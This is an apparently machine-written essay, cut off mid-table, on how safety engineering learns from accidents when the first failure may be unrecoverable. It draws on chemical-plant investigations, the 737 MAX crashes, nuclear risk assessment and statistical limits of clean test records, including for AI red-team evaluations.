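# Learning from accidents when the first failure cannot be undone

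## Learning after a failure and analysing before one

Engineers learn how systems go wrong mainly by studying accidents and by analysing designs before anything has failed. After an accident, investigators work out the causes and recommend changes, and manufacturers, operators and regulators then alter designs or rules to stop the same thing happening again. This is called recurrence prevention, and institutions such as air-crash investigation agencies and the US Chemical Safety Board exist to do it. Before an accident, engineers can search a design for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A structured search for hazards is called a hazard analysis.

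Most industries both learn from failures and analyse them in advance, but they rely heavily on learning from accidents. That works as long as someone is left to apply the lesson. An unrecoverable failure is one after which those affected can no longer correct the system or try again. Preventing recurrence cannot directly address such a failure, because there is no second case to prevent. The problem is an old one in nuclear power and physics, and it has arisen again with AI, where researchers dispute whether the first system capable of unrecoverable harm will have to work safely on the first attempt.

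A disaster's size does not determine whether it is unrecoverable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks separately by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster, or find ways of coping with it, however much it destroys. The paper counts a severe world recession and even a conventional world war as global but endurable. A single death is terminal for the person who dies but personal in scope.

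A failure can also be unrecoverable for some parties but not for others. When a space probe fails beyond repair, the mission is over, but the agency survives and can build another. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, and the chemical industry went on to learn from it. A claim that a failure is unrecoverable should therefore specify for whom. If it is unrecoverable for humanity as a whole, no outside party remains to investigate it.

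### What learning from an accident requires

Suppose a storage tank at a chemical plant overfills and explodes. Several things have to be true before that explosion makes other tanks safer.

- People with the authority to change things survive it.
- Evidence survives too: instrument logs, wreckage, witnesses.
- Investigators can identify a cause, which is much easier when one gauge stuck than when five small things went wrong together.
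- Similar situations will come up again. Other tanks have the same gauge, or somebody is about to build one.
- The owners of those tanks have time to act before the next one overfills.

An unrecoverable failure leaves no one to learn from it. Even when people survive a failure, they may lack the evidence to explain it or the time to correct it. An aircraft can sink in deep ocean with its flight recorders, and a fault can spread through a network faster than anyone can patch it.

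For AI, the need for similar situations looks hardest to meet, since a developer may have replaced a model by the time anyone understands how it failed. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) formalise this concern in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. If the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials carry no information about future ones, and developers cannot use any statistical rule to decide when to stop testing. Their method avoids this problem by assuming that tasks come from a fixed distribution, or from one that differs from it in a known way.

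### A toy model

Suppose a technology can fail in ten independent ways, each at a rate of 5% a year. Nine are survivable, and engineers permanently remove each of those once it has happened, but the tenth is terminal. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Over 20 years the terminal failure has an expected count of 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the chance that it happens is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. The formula doesn't include the other nine failures, so the chance is the same whether engineers fix all nine in the first year or none in 20 years.

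Meanwhile the accident statistics improve. Survivable accidents initially occur at a rate of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 a year, or nearly one every two years. After 20 years engineers have removed between five and six of the nine types on average, which lowers the rate to about 0.17 a year, or one accident every six years. A manager who judged the technology by its accident rate would see a fall of almost two thirds, although the terminal rate has stayed at 5% throughout.

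Lessons from survivable failures may also help prevent terminal ones, because an investigation may find a general problem, such as poor maintenance or an alarm that operators routinely ignore. If each such lesson cuts the terminal failure rate by a fifth of its current value, the chance of a terminal failure within 20 years drops to about 40%. The chance is about 51% if each lesson cuts the rate by a tenth, and about 21% if each cuts it by half.

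Here, "transfer" means how much this spillover of lessons from survivable failures lowers the chance of an unrecoverable one. It is the quantity to look for in every case, because preventing recurrence can affect an unrecoverable failure only through transfer. Even if the first lesson removed all later risk of the terminal failure, there would still be about a 10% chance of that failure coming first, since each of the ten types is equally likely to do so. Getting below 10% requires work before any failure happens.

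The model assumes that every fix works and creates no new hazard, which overstates the benefit of learning from failures. It also treats the ten types of failure as independent. This understates the benefit, because real failures often share causes, and shared causes are the main reason to expect lessons from one type to apply to another.

Li and colleagues' data come fairly close to the version without transfer. They took about 5,000 recorded sessions in which people used AI coding agents, had a language model identify the failures, and sorted these into 538 categories. They tracked the chance that the next session would contain a category not yet seen, as if a developer fixed each category the first time it appeared. That chance fell slowly from about 15% to below 10%. Their method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify, at 95% confidence, that it was under 10%. Fixing the failures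 already seen therefore helps, but the many rare categories keep the chance of a new one high. The method also counts every category equally, however much harm it does. The researchers acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

### What a clean record is worth

Before the first failure, a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. The rule of three, a result from statistics, gives the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible at 95% confidence. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

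James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons in particular to use it, since they might otherwise assume that a technique was safe because no patient had yet been harmed.

For slow hazards, twenty years without a disaster only put an upper limit of about 15% on the yearly rate, three times the terminal rate in the toy model. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years without a disaster, or 300 years at each of 100 identical plants.

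AI developers can run many more trials than that, and it still may not be enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the case of a model that gives no harmful answer to any of 520 test prompts, the size of a widely used public test set. The result bounds the harm rate at 0.57%. A model that in truth gave a harmful answer once in every 1,000 prompts would pass the same test with a clean sheet 59% of the time. The number of prompts needed to keep such false passes under 5% grows quickly as the harm gets rarer:

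| True rate of harmful answers | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Two problems further limit what a clean result shows. First, test sets tend to contain families of similar prompts, so the trials are not independent. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur puts the effective size of the set at about 29% of its nominal size. Second, the bound covers only the mix of prompts in the test. If users send a different mix, a clean result places no limit on the harm rate in use unless someone can show how the two mixes are related. Kaur argues that a clean result is strong evidence against common harms, but not against rare, catastrophic ones.

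If an unrecoverable failure would leave nobody to count it, everyone who counts will find zero such failures, whether the true rate is high or low. A clean record is then even weaker evidence of a low rate than the 3/n bound implies.

The figure 3/n is the upper end of the risk that the trials alone allow, not a sensible estimate of it, because people usually have other relevant knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including that knowledge explicitly as a prior, the probability assigned before seeing the data. They warn that a cautious-looking upper bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision, and conclude that "it is better to be candid than conservative". That seems right, but if trials cannot establish safety, the case for it rests on physical theory, tests of components, knowledge of the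 design, or experience with lesser failures, and somebody has to assess how good that knowledge is.

### The older debate about trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demands for safety in advance did more harm than good. He said so in a letter to *American Scientist* dated April 1979, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) argued that a rule against trying anything without a guarantee would stop nearly everything new, and would have stopped the steam engine. In his view, safety comes from correcting errors over time. First models are rarely reliable and later ones improve, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. He also thought that proving no harm will occur is ruinously expensive, because it means ruling out one hypothetical after another.

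Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers, while resilience is the capacity to cope with the unexpected once it has happened. He wanted a balance between them and would still have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but held that resilience is usually better. He was suspicious of anticipation partly because of who does it. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes the book's description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind".

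Much of this remains true even for unrecoverable failures. Transferring lessons requires survivable failures to learn from, and a society that forbids all trials will have none. Wildavsky warned that anticipating and guarding against every imaginable danger uses up the resources needed to deal with unforeseen ones, and concentrates the response in large organisations that may all be wrong in the same way.

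Wildavsky's argument assumes that somebody survives the error. He wrote that "the second generation can not learn from the first if there isn't one", meaning a first generation of machines that timid people had refused to build. An unrecoverable failure also prevents this learning, because it leaves no second generation to learn. His letter also describes that situation: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." He offered this as a drawback of anticipation, because the evils one can imagine are endless compared with those that have occurred. The drawback is real for an unrecoverable failure, but waiting for experience is not an alternative.

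A group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, studied organisations in which learning by error would be too dangerous. Air traffic control, nuclear power operations and US Navy aircraft carriers all seemed to have far fewer disasters than their hazards suggested. Researchers came to call these high-reliability organisations. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, summarise the traits that later work ascribed to them: safety as a strategic priority, careful design and procedures, redundancy, constant training (often in simulators), a culture of vigilance, and little reliance on trial and error. Staff on the spot make the decisions, while a strong common culture keeps everyone's goals the same.

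The sociologist Charles Perrow had been more pessimistic, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable where parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that trouble in one quickly spreads to others. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two schools by considering how organisations change over time. On this account, a good safety record breeds complacency, practice drifts away from written procedure, and an organisation that was once reliable becomes prone to the accidents Perrow described. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both schools, in part for confusing reliability with safety, since a system can consistently do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm.

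The high-reliability research is encouraging, but it probably applies less to unprecedented failures than it first appears to. Controllers and deck crews repeat the same operations many thousands of times and constantly see small errors, so they have plenty of survivable experience to learn from. The researchers also chose organisations that had done well so far, and by the rule of three, a good record is weak evidence about very rare disasters.

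Bostrom took the position furthest from Wildavsky's, but only for existential risks, which he defined as those whose adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He wrote that such risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people must foresee new kinds of threat, act before the harm, and accept the moral and economic costs of doing so. He added that institutions shaped by ordinary disasters may be inadequate for managing these risks, and that people may struggle to take seriously something they have never witnessed.

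This is close to true by definition of the terminal event itself. It leaves open how much people can learn from lesser failures with related causes, which is the subject of most of Wildavsky's case. Wildavsky and Bostrom also disagree less than their slogans suggest, since Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm covers much of what worried Bostrom. Their harder disagreement is over how well foresight works. Bostrom shows that dealing with existential risks requires foresight, but not that people have it, and answering Wildavsky's doubts about that would take evidence from actual cases.

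## Accident investigation: the Chemical Safety Board and reactive chemicals

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) works almost entirely on preventing accidents from recurring. Congress created it in 1990 to investigate accidental chemical releases, and it began work in 1998. Its staff of about 40 investigate why accidents happen, publish their findings and try to persuade others to act on them. It cannot write rules, issue fines or close a plant. The CSB has worked on runaway chemical reactions for most of its existence, so its record on them is a fair test of what investigation can achieve without the power to compel change.

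Many industrial reactions give off heat, and heat makes most reactions go faster. As long as the cooling system removes heat as quickly as the reaction produces it, the temperature holds steady. If cooling falls behind, the mixture gets hotter, reacts faster and produces still more heat. Gas and vapour build up until a relief valve lets them out or the vessel bursts. Large vessels are more dangerous because a batch produces heat in proportion to its volume but loses it through the walls. A vessel with 1,000 times the volume and the same shape has only 100 times the wall area, so a recipe that needs no cooling in a laboratory flask may need a lot in a factory.

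### How an investigation works

Since March 2020, plant owners have had to report to the CSB any accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial property damage. According to the CSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), owners reported 120 incidents in the year to September 2025, and the agency sent investigators to six. The CSB has begun publishing short summaries of some of the others.

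The CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes the investigation of an explosion at a small chemical maker in Jacksonville, Florida. Investigators reached the site the next day, while the fire still smouldered. Once police and federal agents had ruled out a crime, the team interviewed employees, emergency crews and neighbours, and mapped where the pieces of the reactor had landed. They surveyed 32 damaged buildings and used the damage to estimate the size of the blast. A laboratory then ran the company's recipe in small sealed cells to see how the reaction behaved without cooling.

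The next step is to separate the root cause from the contributing causes. At T2, the investigators ruled out contamination, wrong quantities and overheating, which left insufficient cooling as the remaining explanation. They never established which part of the cooling system had failed, but this mattered less because the system had no backup and any of half a dozen single faults could have stopped it. They concluded that the root cause was that T2 "did not recognize the runaway reaction hazard".

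Finally, the CSB addresses recommendations to whoever could prevent a repeat, which may be the company, a trade association, a body that writes engineering codes, or a regulator. No recipient has to follow them, though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Labor Department must reply in writing within 180 days. Courts cannot admit the CSB's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, which probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. The whole process is slow. The four reports the CSB finished in fiscal 2025 took between 12 and 15 months each, and the T2 report took 21 months.

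Staff then track each recommendation until the agency closes it. By September 2025 the CSB had issued 1,025 recommendations and closed 902, or 88%. The closed group includes recommendations that recipients refused or that newer ones replaced, so 88% is not the share adopted. Even for an adopted recommendation, closure reflects only what the recipient had done by that date, which can mean little, as later events at a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, showed.

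### The 2002 study

In 2002 the CSB published a study of 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. The accidents killed 108 people. Runaway reactions accounted for 35% of the accidents, and many happened at small manufacturers.

Two federal rules already required some chemical plants to analyse their hazards in advance. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992, and the EPA followed in 1996 with its Risk Management Program rule, which is meant to protect the surrounding public. The rules apply only to plants that hold flammable or listed substances above certain quantities, and more than half of the 167 accidents involved chemicals the rules did not cover.

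A list works well enough for toxicity and flammability, which are properties of a substance, but reactivity often depends on which substances are together, at what temperature and in what vessel. The EPA considered reactivity when it drew up its list but left it out, citing "insufficient technical information for developing criteria". The CSB nevertheless asked both agencies to extend their rules to reactive hazards, including those that arise from mixtures and process conditions. The EPA's difficulty was real, but it looks solvable. The CSB has since suggested criteria that would not require a fixed list, such as the heat a reaction gives off or an industry's accident history.

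### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2's owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had a business blending solvents. In 1998 a distributor asked them to make a petrol additive called MCMT (methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl). Neither had worked with reactive processes before, and they took two years to agree. The chemist worked mainly from patents of the 1950s and 1960s, which described how to make the substance but not what could go wrong. He ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, never taking the mixture above 380°F (193°C), and saw no extreme heating.

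In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound dissolved in a solvent. The CSB's laboratory tests showed that this intended reaction accelerated at about 350°F. Above 390°F (199°C), a second, far more violent reaction began between the sodium and the solvent. Pressure rose at 32,000 pounds per square inch (psi) per minute and burst the test cells. The chemist's tests had come within 10°F of the temperature at which this second reaction began, and the investigators thought the owners probably never knew about it.

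The full-scale reactor held 2,450 gallons, more than 9,000 times as much as the laboratory one. If the two had the same shape, the larger one had about a twentieth of the wall area per litre. The small reactor had needed no cooling. The first full-scale batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly, and T2 added cooling to that step. The reaction in Batch 5 ran away. Batch 10 also got hotter than expected, though less severely. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so it never isolated the problem. After Batch 11, the engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. From Batch 42 onwards, T2 made each batch a third larger, with no record of any new analysis.

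By December 2007 T2 had made 174 batches without an explosion. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the explosion rate was 3/174, or about one in every 58 batches, even if all the batches had been alike. T2 was by then making three batches a week, so its record was compatible with an explosion about every 19 weeks.

On the afternoon of 19 December, during Batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem and had a colleague phone the owners. The engineer came back, went to look at the reactor and motioned workers away because he expected a fire. He then returned to the control room, 50 feet from the reactor. Ten minutes after the phone call, the reactor burst with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed him, the operator and two other employees, and injured 32 people, 28 of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

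One of T2's design consultants had told the company it needed a HAZOP, a study in which a team looks for ways each part of a design could depart from its intended operation. The investigators found no evidence that T2 ever did one. They thought a thorough HAZOP would probably have prompted tests of the reaction and exposed the limits of the cooling and relief systems. The remedy could have been as cheap as changing the pressure setting of the rupture disc, a plate that bursts to let pressure out. T2 had sized the disc for normal operation only, and it burst at 400 psi. The same disc set at 75 psi would likely have vented the mixture during the first reaction, before the second could start.

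T2 was the kind of plant the 2002 study had described. It was small, its owners did not understand the reaction they were running, and neither federal rule covered it. It had also had three warnings of its own. The owners learned from them, but only narrowly. They added cooling and adjusted the recipe, but they treated each warning as a production problem and did not ask what would happen if the cooling stopped.

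### Louisville, 2003 and 2024

The D.D. Williamson plant in Louisville made caramel colouring by heating sugar syrup with other ingredients. In April 2003 operators overheated a tank that had no relief valve. It burst and killed a worker. Because the plant stored ammonia, the EPA's rule required the company to review the hazards of its process. The CSB found that it had never done so and recommended that it adopt a procedure for evaluating hazards.

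Twenty-one years later a reactor at the same plant exploded and killed two people. In the CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), investigators traced what had become of the first lesson:

- **2007.** The plant cut its ammonia stock below the EPA's threshold, so the EPA's rule no longer applied to it.
- **2008.** Consultants led a HAZOP of the four reactors. They recommended measuring the heat of reaction between two ingredients, ammonium bisulfite and ammonia.
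- **2009.** The CSB closed its recommendations, judging the company's action acceptable. A court-approved settlement with the EPA obliged the company to carry out what the HAZOP had recommended.
- **2012.** The company tested one recipe, Product 034. In a closed container it produced a great deal of heat and gas.
- **2013.** The company fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made Product 034. It tested no other recipe and never updated the HAZOP.
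- **2015.** The EPA ended its oversight.
- **2021.** The company installed two second-hand reactors and copied the relief system of Reactor 2, which still had the smaller valve. Staff noted that the new reactors needed a hazard analysis, then decided they didn't, because the design was a copy. Nobody on the design team knew about the 2012 test. Givaudan, a Swiss maker of flavours and fragrances, bought the company that December.

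The 2008 HAZOP team foresaw that a vent valve might fail and raise the pressure, which is how the 2024 accident began. They did not foresee that sugar could decompose fast enough to overwhelm the relief valve they relied on as a safeguard. The test they requested was meant to check for a different reaction, but it still revealed the danger because Product 034 contained corn syrup. After the 2024 explosion, the CSB heated the sugar ingredient alone and saw similar behaviour. D.D. Williamson had never asked which ingredient was responsible, and had treated the test result as specific to Product 034 when it was largely due to the sugar.

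On 12 November 2024 the plant was making Product 484 in Reactor 6, one of the two installed in 2021. The plant had made Product 484 since at least 2012, and at least four times in that reactor in the previous month. Some decomposition of sugar was a normal part of the process, and an open vent kept it under control. At 2:39 pm the vent valve closed when it should not have. The temperature and pressure climbed despite the cooling water. The relief system opened at 75 psi but let out too little to stop the rise, and the pressure had reached at least 237 psi when the reactor burst at 2:57 pm.

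The control room was 40 feet from the reactor and was not built to withstand a blast. It collapsed on the two employees who died. The plant's written procedure required staff to evacuate once the reactor passed its safe limits, which would have given them about three and a half minutes. Managers had not trained staff properly on those limits or installed an alarm to signal when the reactor passed them, so staff stayed to work out what was wrong.

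As at T2, investigators could not discover why the part that started the accident had failed, and they never found one component of the valve. But they could show that the relief system would have needed to be four times larger. If capacity is roughly proportional to the size of the opening, even copying the bigger valves of 2013 might not have been enough, because their openings were only about two and a half times as large. To design Reactor 6's relief system correctly, the designers would have needed to know the reason for the earlier fix as well as the fix itself.

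The CSB counts the 2003 investigation as a success in its statistics. The company commissioned a hazard study and wrote better safety policies, but it largely failed to follow those policies once the government had stopped checking.

### What became of the 2002 recommendation

In its May 2026 report on Louisville, the CSB again lists the regulatory coverage of reactive hazards as a safety issue and repeats its requests to OSHA and the EPA. By the time of the T2 report, the EPA required plants under its rule to report reactive accidents, and OSHA had worked to raise awareness of them. But neither agency has extended its rule to cover more reactive chemicals, which the CSB asked for in 2002.

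The CSB counts 15 accidents since 2002, including Louisville, that involved reactive chemicals that the two rules did not cover. These accidents killed 31 people, 15 of them in the 2013 explosion at the West Fertilizer Company in Texas. Comparing those 31 deaths with the 108 in the original study can't show whether safety has improved, because the later count includes only accidents that the CSB investigated and that fell outside the rules.

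The CSB believes that a wider rule, by requiring hazard analysis, would have given the designers of Reactor 6 at the Louisville plant much better opportunities to learn about the sugar. That is plausible, but the EPA's rule applied to the plant from 1999 until 2007, and the company ignored its duty to review hazards until a worker had died. The company ran the crucial 2012 test under a court-approved settlement and did no more testing than the settlement required. After the 2024 explosion, which did about $40 million of damage, Kentucky's penalties for safety violations came to $7,000. A wider rule would probably have helped, but mostly to the extent that somebody enforced it.

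Voluntary action by companies has a worse record. After a 2005 refinery disaster in Texas City, Carolyn Merritt, then the CSB's chair, told Congress that "the problem with voluntary programs is not everyone volunteers".

### The agency's own future

At the end of September 2025, only two of the five seats on the CSB's board were filled. By early 2026, the Trump White House had asked Congress to end the agency's funding in five consecutive budget requests, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, and Congress had refused every time. It approved $14 million for fiscal 2026. The administration argued that the CSB duplicates much of what the EPA and OSHA can do, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*.

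The Louisville case gives that argument some support, because EPA enforcement brought about the 2012 test, which the CSB could not have compelled. But a regulator mostly checks whether a company broke the rules. T2's process lay outside the main federal safety rules for chemical processes, and that gap was the most important finding about the rules. Neither the EPA nor OSHA is well placed to criticize its own rules for it.

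In the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*, the administration again proposes $0 for the agency. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, an early version of the House spending bill would have provided $8 million. The version the committee reported on 5 June 2026 provided $14 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). Ten days earlier, a chemical storage tank had failed in Longview, Washington. Ludwig's *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (2026) covered both the deaths and the threat to the agency. It is unclear whether the accident contributed to the increase in proposed funding.

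Congress has not settled the CSB's full-year funding for 2027. It passed a stopgap law instead, and both chambers had drafted their stopgap bills to hold agencies like the CSB at 2026 levels. The U.S. House's *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), in a draft dated 8 December, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. The CSB has survived so far, but it cannot plan far ahead, even though its investigations take longer than a year.

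### Why aviation has done better

Like the CSB, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, cannot issue rules. Yet commercial flying has become much safer during its existence. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, nearly a fortyfold improvement. Investigation does not explain all of this, since engines, navigation and pilot training in simulators also improved, partly for other reasons. But several features of aviation make an investigation more useful there than in a chemical plant.

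The largest difference is probably that airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft in much the same way, so a fault found in one very likely matters to the rest. Chemical plants differ from one another, and as Louisville showed, even two reactors in the same building can differ in the one feature critical to safety.

Airliners also carry crash-protected recorders for flight data and cockpit sound. At Louisville, nobody had recorded the position of the vent valve, so investigators had to infer it from the angle of a technician's wrench in surveillance footage and from readings elsewhere in the system.

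Finally, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order every US operator of an aircraft type to make a change. After an airliner flew into a Virginia hillside in December 1974 and killed 92 people, the FAA gave airlines about a year to fit large aircraft with a device that warns of approaching ground. The FAA is sometimes slower. After a fuel-tank explosion destroyed a TWA jumbo jet in July 1996, the NTSB called that December for measures against flammable vapour in fuel tanks, but the FAA did not issue the main rule until 2008. That took twelve years, but the CSB has still not secured a comparable rule on reactive chemicals after twenty-four years.

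### The 737 MAX and the time a lesson takes

Even with all these advantages, a second accident can come before anyone has fixed the cause of the first. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX had software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and on this aircraft that sensor was giving false readings.

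The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, cut the power to the motor that MCAS was driving and landed safely. Their written report left out the most important details, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

Investigators recovered the flight data recorder within days, and by 7 November the FAA had issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of an existing procedure for a runaway motor, which the earlier crew had used. The FAA did not ground the aircraft. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials judged that the directive would limit the risk while Boeing rewrote the software.

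On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down in much the same way and killed 157 people. Its crew did cut the power to the motor, but they could not move the control surface by hand, and they switched the power back on. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days. Indonesian investigators published their final report on the first crash in October 2019, more than seven months after the second. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

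People had learned a good deal from the first crash within ten days, but they did not yet have a repaired aircraft, and their interim measure relied on an assumption about pilots that turned out to be wrong. The expected number of repeats before a fix is roughly the failure rate per aircraft, times the number of aircraft flying, times the delay. A large fleet of identical machines makes each lesson more valuable, but it also gives the same fault more chances to cause another accident before the repair is ready. Many copies of one AI model would pose the same problem, although a developer might be able to correct or withdraw them faster.

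The lesson could have been learned before the first crash. Investigators for a US House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot faced an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. The pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

### What helps before the first accident

In each of these cases, somebody had met a version of the problem before it killed anyone: a runaway batch at T2, a test result at Louisville, and a simulator session at Boeing. The hardware had almost nothing in common, but people at all three companies treated the warning as a local matter and moved on. Investigations produce many lessons of this kind, and they ought to transfer well because they concern how organisations handle bad news, not the chemistry of any one product. Someone reviewing a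 new process could ask why an early batch overheated, or what happens above the highest tested temperature, without knowing of any previous explosion.

Engineering codes can work the same way. The pressure vessel code, which Kentucky had adopted as law, requires owners to identify and provide for every way a vessel could overpressure. An engineer can apply this requirement to a reaction that has never hurt anybody. The Louisville plant had no record of doing this for Reactor 6.

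Training engineers is slower than writing rules, but it reaches further because nobody can write a separate rule for every possible reaction. In 2006 a survey of 180 US chemical engineering departments found that only 11% required students to study process safety. All three of the CSB's recommendations after T2 concerned the education of chemical engineers, and the body that accredits US engineering degrees has since added the hazards of chemical processes to its criteria.

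It is hard to say how much these by-products reduce the chance of a new kind of accident. Accidents that they prevented are never investigated, so they are bound to look less effective in the CSB's files than they are. The files do show that relevant knowledge often existed but went unused. Guidance on runaway reactions was widely available, some of it free, when T2 was increasing its batch size. In these cases, old lessons went unused more because nobody had to apply them than because they didn't fit the new situation. Anyone proposing an AI accident board modeled on the NTSB should probably consider the CSB too, because AI systems vary and change more than airliners do, and investigators may have no regulator ready to act on their findings.

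Codes and training can prompt someone to run a test, but they cannot supply its result. Someone had to heat the mixture past 390°F to learn about T2's second reaction. Chemists can do this with a small amount in a sealed cell, which may burst without hurting anyone. This small failure is similar enough to a full-sized one that engineers can study it to design against the larger accident.

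## Near misses: nuclear precursor analysis and Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers have to learn about the worst reactor accidents from calculations, tests of parts and lesser events at working plants. Some of those events are near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. A near miss is also a precursor if it includes part of a known sequence of events leading to a worse accident. American engineers had described the sequence behind the Three Mile Island accident by 1975 and seen a precursor in 1977, but the accident still happened in 1979.

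### A small event tree

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive products in the fuel continue to decay. This decay heat starts at about 6% of full power. If the fuel does not stay covered with water, it overheats and may melt, which engineers call core damage.

In the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island, pumps push water through the core under high pressure. The hot water gives up its heat in steam generators, which have a separate supply of feedwater. A tank called the pressurizer holds a cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure, and a relief valve at its top opens if the pressure gets too high. If that valve sticks open, the reactor loses water. Operators can stop the leak by closing a second valve in the same line, the block valve. Meanwhile, emergency pumps start automatically and replace the lost water.

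Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often such a sequence would end in core damage. Analysts start from an initial failure, ask in turn whether each safeguard works, and multiply the probabilities along each branch. The resulting diagram is an event tree. Here is a small one for a relief valve that has just stuck open:

| Do operators close the block valve in time? | Does emergency cooling keep running? | Result | Probability |
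|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (90%) | Not needed | Leak stops | 0.9 |
| No (10%) | Yes (99%) | Leak continues, core stays covered | 0.099 |
| No (10%) | No (1%) | Core damage | 0.001 |

The percentages are invented, but the last line matches the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later estimate for a real event of this kind. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. If a valve sticks open once every 50 reactor-years, this path leads to core damage once every 50,000 reactor-years.

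The 1% has to be the chance of losing emergency cooling when the operators have already failed to notice the open valve. Suppose a crew confused enough to miss the valve also turns off the cooling half the time. Core damage then follows 5% of stuck valves, or once in 1,000 reactor-years, fifty times as often as with the 1% figure. An analyst who treats the two safeguards as independent will miss this increase.

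Engineers can use the method before any core has melted, but they have to think of the path to a melt and know the failure rates for valves, pumps and people. They can get the hardware rates from many small breakdowns. It is much harder to estimate how likely a crew is to misunderstand the situation.

### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Norman Rasmussen of MIT led it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version in October 1975. At the time, regulators mainly asked whether a plant could survive the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks were much more likely and could do the same damage. Their median estimates were one large rupture per 10,000 reactor-years and one small leak, from a break half an inch to two inches across, per 1,000. They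 also considered human errors, including ones that later occurred at Three Mile Island.

In 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island criticised the NRC for not using Rasmussen's study systematically when it reviewed plant designs. The commission added that, on the study's figures, the country should have expected such an accident within the 400 or so reactor-years it had accumulated. That is roughly right for a small leak, since 400 reactor-years at one in 1,000 gives an expected count of 0.4. It looks too strong for core damage, because the study put a core melt at about one in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 2% chance over 400. Rasmussen's team had identified the right accident sequence but had probably underestimated how easily operators could bring it about.

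In September 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis criticized the study for understating its uncertainty, and the following January the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. But the Lewis group wanted the method used more. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the group recommended applying it to important precursors "as they appear", and one had already occurred in Ohio.

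### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania both had reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox. The two reactors had nearly the same failure eighteen months apart.

| | Davis-Besse, 24 September 1977 | Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power level | 9% | 97% |
| First trouble | False signal cut off feedwater | Feedwater pumps stopped |
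| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
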